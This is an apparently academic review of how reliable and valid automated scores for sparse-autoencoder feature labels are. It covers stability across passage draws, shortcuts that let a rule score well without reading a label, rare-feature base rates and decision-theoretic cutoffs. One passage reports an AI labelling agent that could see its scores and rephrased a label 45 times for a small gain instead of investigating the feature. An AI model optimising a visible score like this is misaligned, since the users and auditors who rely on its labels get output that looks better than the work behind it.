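One Pythia feature got almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its detection score was .65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −.18 to .73. Because the label hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test passages caused the variation.

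The scorer, Gemini Flash, could also have returned different answers to the same prompt. No experiment reran it on identical prompts, but the wording experiment limits how much this inconsistency could matter. Gemini Flash scored four versions of each label on the same passages, so the errors there include both its inconsistency and any effect of the wording. For simulation, the variance of these errors was only about an eighth of the error variance from new draws. Inconsistency in the scorer can therefore explain only a small part of the instability, unless the scorer was much less consistent in the draw experiment.

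This fits Sunkavalli's finding that models can repeat their own essay scores very consistently. However, Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, and it may have produced only wordings that it interprets the same way. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia instead, the ICC was slightly lower for simulation (.80) and slightly higher for detection (.87), but purity fell from .65 to .46.

The scorer's answer format may add to the noise in simulation. The paper describes simulation as predicting the activation on every token, but the printed prompt instructs the scorer to give one number per text. A correlation based on 20 such numbers has a standard error of more than .20 when the true correlation is near zero, so simulation scores would be unstable even if the scorer were perfectly consistent.

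### The ten best labels

Researchers often want to study the best-described features more closely, so van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the same features ranked highest each time. They measured the overlap between two top-ten lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. They then divided this overlap by the overlap expected between random lists and called the result the lift. A lift of 1 means the overlap is no better than chance.

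When only the wording changed, detection on Pythia had a lift of 43, which means the lists shared nine of their ten features. With a new draw, the lift was 2.1 for detection and 0.8 for simulation, so two lists shared fewer than one feature on average. General shifts in the scores can't explain this, because they don't affect rankings.

Changing the explainer also changed the top ten more than we would expect from the ICC. Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of .75 across explainers, but the top-ten lists had only about one feature in common, a lift of 2.6. Ties are a likely reason, because detection scores move in steps of .05 and many labels share the same score. One changed answer can then move a label into or out of the top ten.

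Similar labels did not guarantee similar scores, so comparing labels cannot replace repeating the scoring. Across draws, the labels for a Pythia feature had an average similarity of .89, where 1 means identical, but their simulation and purity scores hardly agreed.

### The Stability Check

van der Ben and colleagues' Stability Check sets a pass mark for each of these measures when one part of the procedure varies. The ICC must be at least .50, where the "moderate" band begins in Koo and Li's guideline, and the lift must be at least 2. van der Ben and colleagues recommend varying the random draw by default, because it is cheap to repeat and often the least stable part.

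On their own data, none of the four tests reaches an ICC of .50 on either model when the draw of passages changes. When only the wording changes, simulation, detection and purity all pass on both models. The result depends heavily on which part of the procedure the researcher varies. A researcher who varied only the wording could report a pass for scores whose order would change with new passages.

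Another weakness of the pass mark, shared by any fixed cutoff for an ICC, is that scores with similar errors can fall on opposite sides of it. On Apertus, detection scores clearly failed in the draw experiment, with errors of about .05, and clearly passed in the wording experiment, with errors of about .04. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest comparing an ICC with the values that other studies report, but the standard deviation and the typical error would help more. A researcher choosing between two labels could then see whether a score of .75 is distinguishable from .65.

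The pass mark for rankings is lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists reach a lift of 2 if they share only about 0.8 features on average. Detection on Pythia passes with a new draw, but almost all of its ten best labels would change.

A procedure that fails can often be improved. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging detection scores over five draws would raise the ICC on Pythia from .18 to about .52. On Apertus, it would take about 14 draws to exceed .50. Longer tests should help in the same way. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per label in their main comparisons, ten times as many as van der Ben and colleagues. If all the errors came from the choice of test passages, a test that long would have an ICC of about .68 on Pythia and .43 on Apertus.

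van der Ben and colleagues also ask researchers to report the body of text, how they selected the passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. The scorer is missing from this list, although changing it can also change the scores.

### Texts against raters

van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much each part of the procedure contributed to the variance of the scores. They also compared three SAE designs, to see whether the scores depended more on the design or on the procedure. The table gives the percentages for Pythia first and Apertus second:

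| Test | Body of text | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

The choice of texts, which covers the first two columns, accounts for 85% to 88% of this variance in simulation and purity, and for 63% to 80% in detection. The explainer never accounts for more than 11%. Each row adds up to about 100% with no share for stable differences between features, so these are shares of the variance from the five listed sources, not of all the variance in the scores. They are also approximate. The effect of the draw on simulation with Pythia is 59% in the paper's main text but 50% in its detailed table. Some of the share for the body of text may reflect features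 that really are specialized.

The scorer has no column because it never changed. In the other studies, capable models judging the same material usually ranked features similarly. The correlations were .85 to .91 among the four larger models in the intruder task and .81 to .94 between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, though only .65 for the rubric ratings in Liu and colleagues' study. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests, scores from different draws of passages showed almost no agreement in simulation and little in detection. For short tests with a recorded answer key, the passages therefore seem to cause much more of the instability than the choice between two good scorers. The choice of scorer matters more when one scorer is weak, as Llama 3.1 8B was, or when a rubric leaves more to the rater's judgment.

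In a direct comparison, several scorers would judge the same labels on the same draws. This would also show whether some scorers do better than others on particular passages, which separate experiments can't show. The draw experiment on Pythia took 5,970 language model calls, including those for writing the labels, so repeating the scoring with two more models would take fewer than 12,000 more.

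## What agreement between raters cannot show about a label

A label can mislead the person who uses it even if raters agree on every passage and the label scores above .90 each time someone repeats the test. This can happen in two ways that reliability coefficients don't reveal. The score may measure something other than what the user needs to know, which is a failure of validity, or the label may be accurate but the feature less useful than the label suggests.

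### High scores without the label

In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for ways to answer correctly from the marks alone, using 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Neuronpedia had cut the active passages to 17 tokens around the point of highest activation, so the peak was on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The middle token was therefore nearly always marked in active passages and almost never in inactive ones.

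Answering "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark, without reading the label, gives a balanced accuracy of .979. The language models that did the scoring used the labels and averaged .838. Two raters who both followed the rule would agree perfectly with each other and almost perfectly with the answer key, regardless of the labels. Adding more such raters would not help, because agreement cannot reveal an error that all the raters share.

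The .979 depends partly on Chen's guess about which version of the scoring program Neuronpedia had used. Neuronpedia stored the passages and the models' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code. In an active passage, the program marks every token whose activation is at least .3 of the passage's highest. In inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions, but it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the positions never change within a test. That seed depends on the version of the program.

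A wrong seed would change only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions are drawn at random, the rule's expected score falls to .880, and it beats the models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. But inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts the marks, wherever they are, scores .969. The main finding therefore holds even if Chen guessed the wrong seed. The current version of delphi has a similar flaw, because it marks one particular position in every inactive passage and in only 4.3% of active ones.

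The models may not have taken the shortcut. Chen checked three models on the first 50 features, where the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer in 16 passages per model. Two of the models followed the mark in two of the 16 passages, and the third in one. With so few passages, the true rate could still be above a third, but the results suggest that the models mostly judged the words. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule did well, but the models and the rule may both do better on features with sharp peaks.

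Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the label. The score would count as evidence about the label only if it beat that baseline, and if it fell to the baseline or below when the scorer received another feature's label instead. For rules that use only the marks, the baseline has a simple formula:

best balanced accuracy from the marks = (1 + D) ÷ 2

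A rule that uses only the marks will pick out some share of the active passages and some share of the inactive ones. D is the largest difference between those two shares that any such rule can produce. If the middle token has a mark in 97% of active passages and 1% of inactive ones, D is at least .96 and the baseline is at least .98. If the marks followed the same patterns in inactive passages as in active ones, D would be 0 and no such rule could score above .50. Chen derived this remedy but has not tested it.

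When GPT-4 simulated 400 of the neurons that OpenAI labelled in 2023, its predictions had an average correlation of .160 with the real activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active passages first, and a baseline that predicts activity on every token of those five gives .227. GPT-4 was not given the order, so it could not have used this method. But its score alone doesn't show that it could identify which words within a passage mattered.

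Simulation scores can depend on the labels when the passages are better. Chen cut new passages at random points, so that the peak activation could be anywhere, and tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, the average correlation between its predictions and the activations was .331 with the right labels and .013 with shuffled labels. The best rule based on position alone scored .015, so Jev clearly used the labels.

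Its scores on Neuronpedia's original passages were higher, at .478, but ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of .73 between the two sets. Chen concludes that the test did not show any harm to the ranking, though with one scorer and 49 features it could have missed a partial change. The cues are a validity problem that mainly affects how high the scores are. They may do little damage to comparisons between features, but they make it hard to defend a label cutoff of .80 on a test where a rule can score .979 without the label.

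### Rare features in ordinary text

A detection test often has as many texts where the feature is active as texts where it is inactive, but most features are inactive on nearly all ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using a label is right on 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones, and the feature is active on 1 text in 1,000. In a collection of 100,000 texts, the scorer correctly flags 90 of the 100 active texts and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The feature is active on only 90 of the 10,080 flagged texts, or 0.9%.

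The label's balanced accuracy is .90, or .80 after correcting for chance, which would meet the strictest of the usual cutoffs for agreement. If a second rater flagged exactly the same texts, the two raters would agree perfectly, but more than 99% of their flags would still be wrong.

Balanced accuracy is also nearly useless for telling how serious the problem is. In this table, the scorer always recognizes 90% of active texts and only its success on inactive texts changes:

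| Inactive texts correctly rejected | Balanced accuracy | Wrong flags per 100,000 texts | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | .900 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 99% | .945 | 999 | 8% |
| 99.9% | .950 | 100 | 47% |
| 99.99% | .950 | 10 | 90% |

The last two scorers have the same balanced accuracy to three decimals, but about half of one scorer's flags are wrong, compared with about a tenth of the other's. A test with 100 inactive passages can't distinguish them, since both would usually reject all 100. Even a scorer that wrongly flagged 3% of inactive texts would reject all 100 about one time in twenty, even though fewer than 3% of its flags in ordinary text would be correct.

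This matters most to an auditor who uses the label to predict when the feature will be active. If they expect it to respond to every text the label covers, they will nearly always be wrong. The label is more useful once the feature is active and the auditor wants to infer what the text is probably about, because 90% of active texts fit the label.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a label that could get a perfect simulation score although half of what it covers is wrong. The label is "year 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". OpenAI's test used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in 1 passage in 1,000, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the test will almost never reveal the mistake.

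Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scoring formulas for this kind of weakness. They took a description that fitted a neuron and made it either too narrow, by removing about half of the texts it covered, or too broad, by adding about as many random texts as it already covered. Either change should lower the score. A formula passed if the score fell by more than .001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of the test.

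Only five formulas passed, including the Pearson correlation and F1. Balanced accuracy usually fell when a description became too narrow but often hardly changed when it became too broad. For a feature that is active on 1 text in 1,000, doubling the texts that a perfect label covers adds one wrong text per 1,000, which lowers balanced accuracy from 1 to .9995. F1 drops from 1 to .67 because half of the texts the label covers are now wrong. The correlation passed on a random sample of texts but failed when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's test. F1 would also lose its advantage if the feature were active on half of the test texts, because such a test set would seldom include any of the wrongly covered texts.

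Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the formulas on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored .88, F1 .81 and balanced accuracy .80. Balanced accuracy is therefore still a reasonable way to separate correct labels from wrong ones, but it is not valid to read a balanced accuracy of .90 as the chance that the label's predictions will be right in ordinary text.

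A researcher can estimate that chance by reporting the two success rates separately, along with how often the feature is active. For rare features, though, the estimate requires thousands of texts that don't activate the feature, or a search for ones that also fit the label. Having a language model write such texts is quicker, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based only on generated texts favour labels that are too narrow, because the texts cover only part of what activates the feature.

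### Accurate labels in random networks

Researchers often use high label scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the language model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using networks that had learned little or nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights, then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

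The test could still detect a complete absence of pattern. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the network's input with fresh noise for every token, so the same word never had the same input twice. Scores then fell close to chance. A random network with normal input scores better because it scrambles words consistently, so an SAE can learn to recognize the scrambled version of "dog".

The label "the word dog" would then be accurate, and its high score would be justified. The score would be valid evidence that the label describes what activates the feature, but not that the network had learned anything about dogs.

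Heap and colleagues defend SAEs in much the same way. They accept that SAEs may find learned features in trained networks, but deny that high average scores show it. They could, however, distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract things.

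*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least .8 with its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features per SAE and tested each label on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. Labels from the restricted SAE scored .87 or .88 on average (the paper gives both figures), and those from an ordinary SAE scored .90.

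This baseline is only partly random. A cosine similarity of .8 allows training to turn a direction by about 37 degrees, so the component added by training can be .6 as long as the whole direction. The encoder was also trained without this limit, and it determines when a feature is active, which is all that detection tests. The version with random, fixed encoder directions is a fairer baseline for label scores, and only about 30% of its features scored above .70. The label scores did distinguish that SAE from a normal one, although 30% is still a lot for random activation patterns.

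Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs found. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. Nobody can run this check on a real language model, because its true features are unknown. A label may therefore accurately describe a direction that the SAE found but the language model does not use as a unit.

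### Features that miss cases

A feature can also be active only on texts that fit its label, yet stay inactive on many other texts that fit just as well. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens with a method that doesn't use labels. They gave a language model 15 passages in which a feature was active and had the model write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

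They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features in their sample with label scores of at least .90, 82 scored .50 or less on sensitivity, and 23 of those scored .20 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of .70 would score .50 or less about 15% of the time, but .20 or less only about once in 600 tests, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 23.

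The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each passage came from. These raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its active passages. Real active passages got that rating 83% of the time. The raters therefore agreed that the new passages belonged with the others, even though the feature did not respond to them.

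One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because another feature already covers algebra and the SAE's training rewards using few features at once. Rewriting the label would not fix this, because the fault is in the feature. An auditor who used a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm could therefore miss some harmful requests.

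Most of the high-scoring features did well, with about 94% above .50. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out nearly 80% of the features they first drew, because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages. They acknowledge that the remaining features may be simpler than average. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, so the problem may be worse in the largest SAEs.

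### What activates a feature and what it does

Detection, fuzzing and simulation test what activates a feature. People who steer a model need to know how changing the feature affects the model's output, and a good score on these tests is weak evidence about that.

The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL neurons showed this early on. It tested 300 labels with simulation scores of at least .8. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test cases that its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active. Labels with higher simulation scores did not do better on this test, but all the scores were between .8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

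The study then tested whether the neurons affected the output in the way their labels suggested. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the method could detect larger effects.

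Those were single neurons in an old model, and SAEs are supposed to provide better units. The newer evidence is somewhat more favourable. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares whole SAEs and reports a Kendall correlation of about .30 between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how well the SAE works for steering. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

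Puri and colleagues found average faithfulness scores of only .13 to .21 for automated labels of individual SAE features. A score of .21 means that turning the feature up to its most effective strength added the labelled concept to about a fifth of the outputs that had lacked it. Labels made from the words a feature promotes scored higher, at .29, but were worse at describing what activates the feature. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most features promote a concept related to, but different from, the one that activates them.

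A label that describes only the input has not failed if nobody claims more for it. Validity fails when someone uses the label's score to justify steering. A low faithfulness score can also result from the feature itself, since some features may have little influence on the output regardless of their labels.

### When experts' labels score worse

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported on the forum LessWrong that labels written by careful experts scored poorly, which would be surprising if the scores measured quality. They compared three sets of labels for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Human interpretability researchers wrote one set after studying the features on Neuronpedia, testing prompts and steering the model. An AI agent with similar tools wrote another, and delphi produced the third from example passages alone.

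| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | .580 | .589 | .859 |
| AI agent | .809 | .765 | .875 |
| delphi | .851 | .788 | .875 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, penalized careful labels. For a feature that responds to "so far", delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored .975 on detection, while the experts' label, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored .59. The experts' label covers everything that delphi's does, so a competent scorer should have recognized the same passages with either one. The extra phrases could have caused a few false alarms at most. The most plausible explanation for this low score is that the scorer had trouble with the longer label.

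The embedding scores also support this. The experts' labels scored nearly as well as the automated ones under embedding scoring, which doesn't require a model to give yes-or-no answers. Their labels seem to have been about the right subjects, and the problem arose when a model had to use them to answer yes or no.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features limit the scores, because many have no pattern that a sentence could describe. The best detection and fuzzing results varied a lot between features, and the average of the best overall scores fell from .92 for features that responded mostly to one token to .77 for those whose activity was most spread out. This may explain why the agent could not beat delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse than both on the same features.

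Some of the experts' labels may simply have been worse for predicting activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by criteria they had set themselves, such as covering edge cases and mentioning effects on the output. The experts wrote that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That may be the most useful thing to know about the feature, but it does little to help a scorer recognize the passages that come before such a word. The experts' label scored .55, and delphi's scored .855. Here the score may fairly measure how well the label predicts activation, but not how well it explains the feature.

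The same model also wrote the automated labels, so it may have found its own style easier to apply. Giving people the detection test with both sets of labels would show whether the experts' labels are hard for everyone or only for this scorer. Until then, the result is good evidence that the scores depend on how a label is written, but weak evidence about whose labels are better.

High scores did not guarantee good labels. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked delphi's labels for 50 features by hand, they rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input of features that they thought were mainly about the output. Three were hard to read, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels said that a feature responded to "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in "u".

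The agent was meant to avoid such mistakes, but it could see its scores as it worked. It tested four theories about one feature, then rephrased the label 45 times without investigating further and gained two percentage points. It had a tool for steering the model but seldom used it, because what it learned from steering did not raise the score.

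## Whether the conventional cutoffs are justified for feature labels

A researcher who calls label scores reliable because a coefficient reached .80 is using a number that Krippendorff proposed for content analysis. The case against carrying such numbers over to feature labels has four premises:

- Only the consequences of falling below a cutoff, in a particular use, can justify it.
- The people who proposed the conventional values had other uses in mind, or gave no reason for the exact numbers.
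- A coefficient changes with the items, the raters and the draw of texts, even when the work is equally careful.
- Scores of feature labels vary in the same ways, and people use them for several different purposes.

If all four are true, nobody yet has a good reason to require .70, .80 or any other conventional value for feature labels. One of these values could still suit some use of labels, but someone would have to show that it does.

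### Objections

A shared cutoff for label scores can be useful even if the number is arbitrary, just as a country can choose either side of the road for driving as long as everyone uses the same side. It might make papers easier to compare, and it would stop authors from choosing an easier standard after seeing their results.

Authors can commit themselves without a shared number, though, by preregistering a minimum and the reason for it. The comparison with driving also fails, because both sides of the road are equally safe, whereas a cutoff that is too high makes researchers discard useful scores and one that is too low lets them accept misleading ones. A shared number also doesn't make papers comparable by itself. For example, an author who uses the Stability Check of van der Ben and colleagues can pass or fail the same cutoff by choosing what to vary.

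A benchmark could remove that choice by fixing the texts, the scorer and the procedure. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* used one, SAEBench, to score 90 SAEs in the same way. If every paper used the same benchmark, a given coefficient would mean nearly the same thing across papers, and researchers could start to learn what tends to follow from a coefficient of .60 or .80.

Even a benchmark can't hold the features fixed, because each SAE learns its own. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore could not compute an ICC across SAE designs and compared only the distributions of scores. The choice of texts also affects which features get a score. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in their sample of the Pile, 43 were not active in their Wikipedia sample. If everyone used the same passages, the ranking of SAEs would be perfectly repeatable, but it would still contain error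 from the choice of passages and might change with others. A benchmark with several fixed sets of passages would show how much the ranking changes.

Nunnally's reasoning for requiring a reliability of .90 when a decision depends on one person's score also applies to an auditor who relies on one label. But the figure itself doesn't carry over, because the same reliability allows larger errors when scores are more spread out. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation ranged from .05 for some detection scores to .45 for some simulation scores, so a reliability of .90 would mean a typical error of .016 in one case and .14 in the other. An auditor who requires labels to score at least .80 could ignore the smaller error but not the larger one.

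Feature labels are easier to score than newspaper articles because recorded activations provide an answer key and a model can easily repeat its ratings. These differences make the borrowed cutoffs less relevant. A researcher who can count a scorer's correct predictions has little reason to set a minimum for its agreement with another scorer, and one who can run the scorer more times need not reject a procedure because a single run has a low ICC.

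The answer key does not help with rubric ratings, such as whether a label is clear. Krippendorff's figures are most relevant to these ratings, but so is his condition that the minimum depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be.

### A cutoff for relying on one label

Doctors have worked out how to derive a cutoff from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. The same doctor would want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

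The formula comes from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its derivation. For a feature label, let p be the chance that the label is right, B the gain from relying on it if it is right, and C the loss if it is wrong, both compared with ignoring the label. Relying on it pays on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

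p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table shows the result for four ratios. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen labels that a researcher must check by hand, finding no mistakes, to be 95% confident that the share of correct labels is above the minimum.

| Loss if wrong, compared with gain if right | Minimum chance that the label is right | Labels to check, if all are right |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | .10 | 2 |
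| Equal | .50 | 5 |
| Four times | .80 | 14 |
| Nineteen times | .95 | 59 |

Someone browsing for a feature to study may save an hour if a label is right and loses five minutes if it is wrong. The label then needs only a 5 ÷ 65, or .08, chance of being right, so nearly any label is worth checking. An auditor who uses a label to rule a feature out of an investigation might save an hour if the label is right but lose 19 hours of work if it is wrong, so the label needs a .95 chance of being right.

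People seem able to work with a minimum that varies. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a serious disease. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm, although a model that included intuition and regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone.

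The .80 in the table is the chance that a label is right, which is different from Krippendorff's .80 or a detection score of .80. Researchers can estimate that chance only by checking labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne accepted 31 of the 50 automated labels they checked by hand, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 74%. A label from that set is good enough for browsing, may or may not be good enough when the loss equals the gain, and is not good enough when the loss is four times the gain.

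Whether a label is right also depends on how it will be used. A user who cares only about what activates a feature might accept the seven labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected for describing the input, which would raise the share of labels accepted to 76%.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula applies when a doctor has no further test to order, but an auditor can nearly always read more passages. Suppose that relying on a right label saves 10 hours, relying on a wrong one loses 40, and a two-hour check would settle whether the label is right. Without the check, the auditor should rely on a label only if its chance of being right is above .80. With the check available, the minimum for relying on an unchecked label rises to .95, because below that the expected loss from a mistake is more than two hours. Only labels with a chance between .20 and .95 are worth checking, and these include doubtful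 labels that the auditor could not otherwise use.

The formula gives only a rough minimum, because it treats labels as either right or wrong when many are partly right, and because it depends on losses and gains that people can often only guess. If an auditor knows only that the loss is between two and ten times the gain, the minimum is between .67 and .91. That range is wide, but it still rules out a label with an even chance of being right.

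### A cutoff for comparing two SAEs

Comparing the average scores of two SAEs takes much less reliable scores. Suppose a researcher scores 250 features from each SAE, and the scores have a standard deviation of .15 in both. If the features are a random sample and the errors are independent, then:

standard error of the difference = √(.15² ÷ 250 + .15² ÷ 250) = .013

A true difference of .04 between the averages would be statistically significant about 85% of the time. The observed standard deviation of .15 already includes measurement error. If the true scores have a standard deviation of .10, error accounts for more than half of the observed variance and reliability is only .44, which is below Nunnally's most lenient figure and "poor" on Koo and Li's scale. Yet a perfectly reliable procedure would reduce the standard error of the difference only from .013 to .009, and scoring about 560 features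 per SAE instead of 250 would achieve the same reduction.

This calculation fails if an error affects all of an SAE's features at once, as the draw of passages did in van der Ben and colleagues' simulation scores. On Pythia, the average scores for the five draws had a standard deviation of .24. If a researcher scored each SAE on its own draw, the difference between the SAEs' averages would have a standard error of about .34 from the draws alone, and scoring more features would not reduce it. Detection failed the Stability Check in the same experiment because individual features changed rank between draws, but its average score stayed between .61 and .63, so detection scores could still support a comparison between SAEs.

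If a draw raises or lowers both SAEs' averages equally, using the same draw for both removes that error from the difference between them. The researcher can test this by repeating the comparison on several draws and seeing whether the difference stays about the same. This is a better check than a minimum ICC because it measures the stability of the result the researcher wants to report.

A difference in one kind of score can also be checked against other kinds. On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues found that two SAE designs differed by .44 standard deviations in simulation scores. With 250 features per design, that is about five standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which features were sampled. But the designs differed by only .01 standard deviations in fuzzing scores and .10 in purity scores. The difference in simulation scores may be real, but it is weak evidence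 that one design is more interpretable in general.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Rubric ratings have no answer key, so researchers often decide whether a model is good enough to give them by comparing its ratings with those of the majority of a group of people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that there is no universal standard for how closely the model must agree with the majority. Individual people also differ from the majority, by an amount that depends on the task. Calderon and colleagues propose testing whether the model represents the group as well as one of its members does.

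The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Ties count in favour of both. The model beats the person if a statistical test supports this inequality:

share of items in the model's favour > share in the person's favour − margin

The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. A model that beats at least half of the people passes.

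Suppose three people rate 100 feature labels. Compared with one of these people, the model agrees better with the other two on 10 labels, worse on 12, and equally well on 78. Ties count for both, so the model's share is .88 and the person's is .90. If the results are the same for the other two people, the model passes with a margin of .20 or .15 but fails with a margin of .10.

The choice of margin can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues recommend .20 when the model would replace experts, .15 for skilled workers and .10 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more time and money. They also checked which margins separated the models they tested, and found that nearly every model failed below .05 and passed above .30. Kim and colleagues chose their label cutoff of .35 for a similar reason. Savings in time and money are a better basis for a margin, and Calderon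 and colleagues accept any margin that a researcher can justify, for instance by the consequences of mistakes.

Two of their results show how much the test differs from a fixed cutoff. GPT-4o passed on a task about how pairs of words are related, though it matched the majority on only 38% of items, and failed at comparing chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority on 68%. A fixed minimum of 50% would have reversed both verdicts. The crowd workers in the word task agreed with each other only 33% of the time, compared with 66% for the experts who judged conversations. But passing the word task means only that GPT-4o could replace one of those crowd workers, whose labels may be too inconsistent to use.

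Rare categories are a problem for this test too. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, did far better on the test than stronger models. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases. Scores of feature labels would need the same weighting if, for example, only a few labels were seriously misleading.

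*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that does not require the same people to rate every item. It takes three human ratings per item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the researcher can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of .60, alpha with the model's ratings included must be above .56.

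Omar and colleagues chose the 10% by simulating raters whose accuracy they knew. With 200 items, models that were better than people passed 98% of the time, and worse ones passed less than 5%. They also found that a model giving random answers could pass when the alpha among people was below .1, so they recommend using the test only if alpha is at least .2. This minimum is far below Krippendorff's .667, but unlike the conventional cutoffs, it is based on evidence of what goes wrong when agreement is too low. It applies only to this test, and an alpha of .2 may be much too low for other uses.

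Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 data sets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. All 11 models passed on restaurant reviews, where the alpha among people was .72, and all 11 failed on texts about loneliness, where it was .90. High agreement among people therefore did not mean that a model could replace one of them. One set of images came with correct answers, so they could check the pass or fail results. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

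The method would suit rubric ratings of feature labels. At the pace of the experts in the *DECODE* study, rating 100 labels would take each of three people a little over an hour. For detection, the researcher can use the recorded activations in place of the majority and compare the model's accuracy with each person's, with no margin. Even if the model passes, the people could be wrong, and the scores could change with other passages.

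### Checking scores against usefulness

The most direct way to justify a label score is to test whether it predicts success in a task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* did this for steering, but scored whole SAEs rather than single labels. It used 90 SAEs, spanning three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. Each SAE's interpretability score was how accurately a model could predict from the labels which texts activated the SAE's features.

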